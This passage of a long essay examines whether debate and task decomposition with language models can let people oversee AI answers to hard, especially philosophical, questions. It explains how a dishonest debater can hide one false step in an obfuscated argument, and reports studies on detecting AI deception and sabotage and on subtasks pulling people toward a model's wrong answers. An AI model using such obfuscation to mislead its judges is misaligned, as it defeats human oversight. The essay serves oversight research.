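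Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would make a debate fail, because the honest debater could explain why finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They found nothing comparable that the honest debater could point to in the physics arguments. As far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied, including one about a train on a circular track.

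They also give a recipe for defending a false answer. The debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater then argues first that the claim is true, and second that it supports the answer. If the claim is false, the flaw is in the first half of the argument, and if it is true, the flaw is in the second. The debater can then defend each half in the same way. In the version that Barnes and Christiano work out in formal logic, ten rounds of this produce 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false. The honest expert can say only that any given step is 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has about one chance in ten of finding the false one.

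Splitting the argument further therefore makes the problem worse. After each split, the expert is just as unsure which half to challenge, and the individual steps look more trustworthy.

A dishonest critic can also claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Whichever side is honest, the judge sees a long argument, finds nothing wrong with the steps she samples, and hears an expert insist that one of the other steps is false. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out in part, the debaters' widest disagreement over a bottom-level claim was no more than about 100% confidence against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim before the honest side would win.

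The honest expert may have a good reason for suspicion but be unable to explain it. One commenter on the post gives the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that a certain approach will make things messy. That feeling is hidden state, and a judge who has not solved those problems has little reason to trust it.

Bertrand Russell remarked that it is easier to feel sure that the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the concept of God, is a fallacy than to say exactly where it goes wrong. G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world by saying he was more certain that he was holding a pencil than that all their premises were true. A worker who sees only one premise can't give Moore's answer, because that requires comparing the whole argument with something outside it. Hugh can give it, but he could dismiss a sound argument for a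 surprising conclusion in the same way. Huemer thinks that people who reject the conclusion about the enormous population are doing this.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if they could find a single flaw by searching for it, or if the argument fails only when many of its steps do. They believe that many important decisions lack such an argument. Iterated amplification has the same problem. A person may split a question into parts that the model cannot answer, and the resulting tree can look just like a good one until someone expands all of it.

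### An opponent who only has to be unsure

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the honest opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One system, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the other, Bob, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses one subclaim and labels Bob's estimate too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, and at the end a human judges a single simple claim. Alice scores points for getting the direction of Bob's error right, and she scores more when the error is larger. She can also catch Bob giving new estimates that don't fit his earlier ones.

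Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among 100, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob can say that each is 99% likely to be true but that one is certainly false, so Alice's main claim fails. This is close to what the writer in the preface paradox believes about her book. Alice can't point to the subclaim that Bob overrates. If she picks another and says that he underrates it, he is off by only one percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with computing effort comparable to Alice's, can find estimates that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth.

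Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. If all 100 subclaims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them, he can still insist that one is false. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only one point off on each subclaim, so she gains very little by correcting him. For this reason the guarantee for honest arguments covers only those that are *stable*. If the estimate for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the chance of a wrong verdict on the main claim must be no more than

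ρ × ε

where ρ is a small number. (The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which left an error in its main theorem. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

An argument that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100. In the paper's example of a stable argument, two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the majority decides. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the result, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. To deny the conclusion, Bob therefore has to be off by about 25 points on a typical favourable study, and Alice can catch him.

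Alice may lose with an honest argument if it is not stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this makes the method less useful but not less safe, since a false argument still loses on average. Beth Barnes admired the result but thought it should not change anyone's mind much about the original problem. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a plain outline of the method, she said that the method did not solve the examples she and Christiano had published, and that it ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate.

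*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol in which stable arguments need far fewer checks. Bob either objects that an argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on the argument's structure. Take an argument three levels deep with 99 subclaims at each split, and so 970,299 claims at the bottom. If every split resembles the drug example, each random path has at least one chance in 64 of exposing a false answer, and about 190 paths give a 95% chance. If every subclaim is necessary, the guaranteed chance per path falls to one in 970,299. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can use human judges only by asking for their verdicts.

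There is still little evidence from training. Guan and Hou (2026) trained two small language models to play Alice and Bob on long reading questions in *When Debate Fails*. The models settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimates or gave the judge no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what the models learn in training, and not just to the models' size. But the models had only about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of what today's best systems would do.

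### Are philosophical arguments stable?

Stability depends on how a conclusion relates to its parts, so it varies a good deal within philosophy.

| How the conclusion depends on its parts | Philosophical example | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All n parts must hold | A definition of knowledge has to survive n test cases | n |
| A majority must hold, and two-thirds do | A moral view has many independent arguments for and against it | 4 |
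| One part is enough, and only one holds | One counterexample refutes a definition | 1 |

Gettier's refutation does very well on this measure. To deny that a counterexample exists, Bob has to be completely wrong about the case of Smith and the coins. The case has a few parts, but a judge can check them all. Defending a definition is much harder, because a single overlooked case among thousands would refute it.

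Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might use Lean for precise mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. Many philosophical arguments fall between the two. Like proofs, they need every step to hold, but their steps are matters of judgement. The argument from 100 people to 105 million, for example, needs all 40 of its comparisons to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust arguments that depend so precisely on many imprecise judgements. This gives Hugh a reason to discount the 40-comparison argument even if he can't find a bad step, but little reason to discount Huemer's version, which has only two comparisons.

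A cumulative case with many separate arguments looks more promising. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, but they ask whether a human judge could tell if even three pieces of evidence were independent. This is especially doubtful in philosophy, where a hundred philosophers who share an intuition about the footbridge may have read the same books and met the cases in the same order. If one influence explains all their answers, they count as roughly one piece of evidence.

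The honest Alice must also know the right answer to every subclaim she uses, and the human verdict at the bottom must be correct. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, asked what would happen if people's judgements were systematically biased. Geoffrey Irving, one of the method's inventors, agreed that this could make the answer wrong even if someone checked every branch. If the question is about a drug, researchers can sometimes discover such a bias by running another trial. In ethics, the verdict at the bottom may be that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong, and Singer and his critics disagree about whether that verdict reflects such a bias.

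## What language models have shown about decomposition

Ought's groups could finish only a few reading questions in an hour. A program can send thousands of small questions to a language model, so it can fairly cheaply run trees too large for any team of people. Researchers have tried these trees on puzzles, long documents and web searches, and have separately tested how well models judge ideas that nobody can easily check. None of these experiments was designed to test philosophy, but several bear on premises of the argument for HCH, such as the premise that a worker can find a good way to split a question.

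### From web questions to whole books

In 2019 Ought used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to build a system that split complicated web questions into simpler ones. It got about 30% of them right. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, later tried GPT-3 on nested arithmetic, where the result of one calculation goes into the next. GPT-3 got 66% of the problems right at a depth of one, 39% at two and 17% at three.

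Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had more success with *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their version of GPT-3 summarised passages of a book, then summarised the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could train it by judging its summary of a short passage, without reading the rest. Readers who knew the books gave about 5% of the final summaries a score of 6 out of 7, roughly the average for human-written summaries. The method has the same weakness as the team that read the harbour transcript. Someone summarising chapter two of a detective novel has no reason to mention an unlocked window that will matter in chapter thirty.

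In Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a developer decided how to split up the task of answering questions about research papers, such as what placebo a medical trial had used. The developer wrote a program made of many small calls to a model, ran it, and searched the record for the call that had gone wrong. The developer then split that step further or gave it more context, and ran the program again. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on the placebo question, from 53% to 70% on whether patients had stuck to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language processing papers. These are large gains, but the developer could see which answers were wrong. Someone refining the decomposition of a question in population ethics would have to decide which step had failed without knowing whether the conclusion was false.

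### A million moves without a mistake

The arithmetic test suggests that deep trees are hopeless, because a few errors at each level ruin the result. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that this isn't always so. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least

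2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves

In earlier tests, the leading models of 2025, working alone, usually managed five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

MAKER uses a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the resulting position, and the program passes both to the next call. A call doesn't need a count of the moves already made, even when there have been hundreds of thousands.

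Several calls vote on each move. The program accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of every other answer, and in the full run *k* was 3. Suppose a single call is right with probability p, its errors are independent, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with the right one. The vote then gives the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If a call is wrong one time in a thousand, a run of a million moves without voting has practically no chance of being perfect. If the winning answer must lead by three votes, each move goes wrong only about one time in a billion, and the whole run has a 99.9% chance of being perfect. Each additional vote in the required lead makes mistakes about a thousand times rarer, so a task a thousand times as long would need a lead of only four.

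The calls did sometimes go wrong together. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that confused replies tended to be very long or badly formatted, so MAKER discards such replies and repeats the call. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, but the run finished without a wrong move.

The voting rule works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If a call is right only 40% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct result to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to 2%. On a philosophical question where most workers share a mistaken intuition, more voting would make the tree more likely to return the mistaken answer.

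Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, coming up with a plan, from execution, carrying it out. MAKER had the plan in every prompt, so the experiment tested only execution. They expect that steps calling for insight may carry some uncertainty that no voting can remove. They also leave open whether some important problems can't be split into small enough steps, or whether finding the split would take too much computation. In a preliminary version, some calls propose ways to split a task and others vote on the proposals. It did well at multiplying large numbers, but people have known how to split that task for centuries.

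The Towers of Hanoi is also unusually easy to hand over, because the position of the disks contains everything the next worker needs. In Wei Dai's terms, there is no hidden state to lose. But a philosopher who has spent years on personal identity can't hand over a short list of everything relevant to the next step. MAKER's method would suit the parts of philosophy where someone has already fixed the rules, such as working out what a precisely stated moral theory implies for a million cases, but it would not help anyone choose the theory.

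### Learning how to split from examples

MAKER's developers decided how to split the task themselves. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes an agent called DOLORES that has to work out how to split each new question. Suppose the question is which volleyball court in "the City by the Bay" has hosted the most tie-breaks. DOLORES writes a short program that asks the model directly which city this is (San Francisco), has a fresh copy of DOLORES list the courts, and uses ordinary code to pick the court with the highest count. The fresh copy can split its own task in the same way. Each thread of reasoning stays short, and DOLORES can change the plan when an answer comes back.

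The researchers compared DOLORES with four other ways of organising a model's work, using four sets of difficult questions and three models. DOLORES did best in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and its scores averaged 24.8% higher than those of the strongest alternative. With the other methods, models often stopped too early or made things up, apparently because these methods gave a single thread too much work.

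DOLORES used about 13 times as much text in total, so it might have scored higher just because of the extra text. To test this, the researchers had the strongest rival on each set answer repeatedly until it had used about as much text as DOLORES, then took a majority vote of its answers. Voting changed these scores by at most 0.024, and DOLORES still did better on all four sets. This is good evidence that the splitting itself helped, at least with the one model they used for the check.

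But the researchers had also shown DOLORES how to split tasks. For each set, they made up two or three similar tasks, wrote down how they would reason about them, and turned that reasoning into five to ten worked examples. They then tested one version without the examples and another with written principles for splitting a task in their place. The table gives the scores, out of 1, for the 32-billion-parameter model.

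| Task | Best rival | DOLORES | Without examples | Principles instead of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on the web | 0.230 | 0.241 | 0.139 | 0.117 |
| Long chains of questions about an invented world | 0.252 | 0.369 | 0.113 | 0.080 |
| Questions that combine several invented documents | 0.281 | 0.346 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| Gathering facts from very long transcripts | 0.077 | 0.132 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

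Removing the examples cut the scores by about 70% on average and left DOLORES well behind competing methods. The principles led to slightly lower scores than no guidance. The researchers conclude that current models can't yet do this kind of planning well without people showing them how. That conclusion is too broad, because the models tested had 8 to 70 billion parameters and were far from the best available in 2026. Still, the experiment separates two easily confused abilities, since the same model worked well within a good decomposition but could not reliably produce one.

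This is a problem for a tree that relies on standing instructions. If Hugh tells every copy to look for counterexamples, a human copy will know what he means, but a model may need to see the search done several times. Philosophers could provide such examples for work they already know how to divide, like the search for a fourth condition on knowledge. Nobody could have provided one for Williamson's decision to stop looking for that condition, because it broke with the way people had been dividing the problem. The paper says that DOLORES can't handle new fields that need substantially different splits, and it leaves subjective or ambiguous statements for later work.

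### When the subtasks lose the question

A decomposition can also look sensible but leave out the question it was meant to answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested decomposition on questions a model was least sure about. The model divided each question into about nine subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about, left the rest to people, and combined the answers. This raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points on factual questions and by 25 points on questions about long texts. People had to supply hardly any of the answers on the long texts, so most of that gain probably came from the model.

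Delegation did not help people judge whether an AI system was behaving deceptively. The model had divided the task by the topic of the conversation. If someone was getting advice on gardening, the subtasks were about gardening, and none were about whether the adviser was behaving suspiciously. People could therefore answer every subtask correctly and learn nothing about whether the system was being deceptive. Delegation also lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by about 42 points. The results come from small sets of questions, one model and participants who weren't experts, so the exact sizes of the gains and losses mean little, and the reason for the failure on deception is more informative.

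Philosophers often ask whether an argument as a whole is circular, changes the subject, or was built to justify a conclusion its author already held. If the argument is split by topic, one worker gets a premise about desert, another gets a premise about responsibility, and nobody is asked why the author believes either of them.

Telling the workers what the question is seems to help. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used a revised method in which the model states the overall aim, explains how each subtask bears on it, and can split a subtask again if the answers leave something unresolved. On a set of questions about sabotage by AI agents, groups of three people went from about 61% correct without help to 72% with it, matching the model's own score. On a set about lying, they went from 47% to 48%. The study did not assign people to the two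 conditions at random, and it changed the model and many of the questions as well as the method, so the comparison with the earlier study is loose. But the failure on deception was probably not a fixed limit of splitting.

The revised method had a less visible drawback, because it moved people towards the model's answers whether those were right or wrong. Over all 3,957 questions, accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 64.5%. When the model's own answer was right, people with subtasks were right 11.5 percentage points more often than people without them. When the model was wrong, people with subtasks were right only 21.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% for people without them. On one large set of questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reading its work.

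An example from Shi and colleagues shows how this can happen. A user had asked a chatbot whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and people had to guess which of two replies the user preferred. The replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether the effects resembled what the user had seen in a film. The model's subtasks were to decide whether the user's message mentioned a film (no), whether the reply with the film question contained an irrelevant reference (yes), and which reply was better overall (the other one). All three people who saw these answers chose the other reply. Three people who had no subtasks all chose the reply that mentioned the film, as had the user. Nobody in the experiment could see the earlier conversation, where the film may have come up. The first two answers are reasonable if there was no earlier conversation, and together they make the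 wrong choice seem to follow logically.

A worker is in much the same position when asked "Is anyone made worse off in A+?" before judging whether A+ is worse than A. The subquestion is fair, and the answer is no. But the subquestion also suggests that harm to particular people is what matters, which philosophers disagree about.

### Judging ideas that nobody can easily check

Trees also need workers who can tell a promising idea from a poor one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability on AI safety research proposals. Although this research isn't philosophy, the judgements are partly conceptual because it deals with questions such as what it takes for a model to intend to deceive.

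A model wrote the proposals in answer to research questions, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and where the researchers were very confident, which left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time.

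Someone tossing a coin would do that well on 92 pairs about 4% of the time. Baig and colleagues tested a range of models, so even the best one may have been guessing. Being good at other tasks doesn't seem to help much. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure also calls for some caution. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering, so the 77% describes the cases on which people find it easiest to agree. The estimate also assumes that a different person scores each proposal. For 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement there was 83%. The two figures cover different pairs, but the higher agreement is what one would expect if seeing both proposals helps. A model could also be right when it disagrees with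 the researchers, although nothing in the results suggests this.

A reader of an online post about *TASTE* objected that nobody in the study had enough time. The reader calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that the model wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. This is a good reason not to treat the scores as a measure of anyone's best judgement. The objection matters less for a tree of short-lived workers, because each worker gets roughly ten minutes and doesn't look anything up.

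### How weak judgement spreads through a tree

Suppose that copies of Hugh have suggested 16 approaches to the conflict between the small comparisons in population ethics and the conclusion they lead to. Judges compare the approaches in pairs and keep the better one each time, so the best approach has to win four comparisons. If a judge picks the better of two approaches 60% of the time, the best one survives with probability

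0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

A random draw would select the best approach 6% of the time. Judges who are right 77% of the time would raise that to 35%. In either case, the workers in the tree will probably end up pursuing a different approach. Those further down can't correct this, even if their own work is flawless, because they never see what the judges rejected.

MAKER's voting rule could raise a score of 60% if the model chooses correctly on 60% of its attempts at each pair. A lead of three votes would then give the right answer 77% of the time, and a lead of 12 would give it 99% of the time. But a score of 60% could also mean that the model is always right about 60% of the pairs and always wrong about the other 40%, in which case voting would not raise the score.

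Baig and colleagues found some signs of consistent error. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different research questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. Its overall score implies that it was right about only about four of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. The researchers suspect that models give too much weight to how well a proposal fits the question. If so, a tree would repeat this mistake wherever workers compare answers to the same question, which is the most common comparison in a tree.

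Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about AI and philosophy in the essay that proposes a ladder of graders, giving 60% odds that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even systems that fail would probably get closer than humans do, according to the essay. One argument is that people know many things nobody can verify, such as that stars still exist after they pass permanently out of view. Evolution gave people this ability without selecting for it, so developers who aim directly at philosophical skill should do at least as well. Another argument is that philosophy needs few physical experiments, so progress could be fast once the systems are good enough. Bentham's Bulldog ranks the models of the time above most undergraduates and below doctoral students.

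The argument from evolution is a fair reason to think that philosophical skill is possible in a machine. It gives little evidence about when machines will have that skill or whether developers could recognise it. The essay's plan relies on successive generations of graders, and it works only if each generation can recognise work better than its own. TASTE is a rough test of that ability in a related field, and models have not passed it yet, though human philosophers would do the first round of grading. Bentham's Bulldog also acknowledges that more reasoning might make a system's beliefs more coherent without making them true.

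This optimism doesn't depend on splitting philosophy into parts. In the essay's scenario, a single model becomes a good philosopher, with whatever intuitions and background knowledge that takes. Someone could accept the essay's argument and still expect a tree of fifteen-minute workers to do philosophy badly.

### When one model can read everything

People first proposed trees for workers who couldn't take in the whole problem. That limit matters much less now, because several leading models can accept about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, at once. The whole harbour transcript would fit easily, so a model could identify the order for a replacement part without being told to look for it. It could also read everything the workers in the population tree wrote, compare the first population with the last, recheck each step, and revise its judgment of an early one.

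Models can take in a long text without using all of it well. Meyerson and colleagues point to evidence that models become less reliable as their input grows, and DOLORES shows that shorter threads can help. A capable model can still delegate parts of a problem when that is useful, as a philosopher might ask a colleague to check a proof. In ordinary delegation like this, someone keeps an overview of the whole problem, and the workers don't all have to be limited to seeing a small part of it.

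None of the experiments described here compares a tree with a single undivided model on philosophical questions. A natural first test would use Cooper and colleagues' rated critiques. One copy of a model could read a whole position and rate each critique of it, while a tree of copies, each seeing only one premise or one objection, rated the same critiques. Comparing both sets of ratings with the experts' would give some idea of what is lost when the task is split, though it would not settle any philosophical question.

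The stronger reason to split is that people have to decide whether to trust the answer. A model may read 300 papers on population ethics and recommend giving up transitivity. Hugh can't read them all, and his first reaction to the recommendation is a weak check on it. If the model sets out the claims it relies on, with the cases and arguments for each, he can at least examine some of them. Meyerson and colleagues add that narrow steps are easier to audit, that it would be harder for many separate calls to coordinate on something harmful, and that small models, which they consider safer, can do most of the work.

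This reason is weaker if the model reaches its conclusion first and writes the steps afterwards, because the steps may then have little to do with how it reached that conclusion. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which having a model answer subquestions made its stated reasoning more faithful. Overseers therefore have some reason to want the model to split the question as it reasons, even when it would do as well or better without splitting it.

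The people checking a model's answers also need to stay independent. Shi and colleagues expect that, as models become more capable, people will need evidence, tests or subtasks they can verify in order to judge answers they could not have produced. Yet in their experiment, people with subtasks caught fewer of the model's errors. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study of fact-checking in which people relied on the AI more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. For example, Hugh could read the story of Smith and the coins and say whether Smith knows who will get the job before seeing the model's answer.
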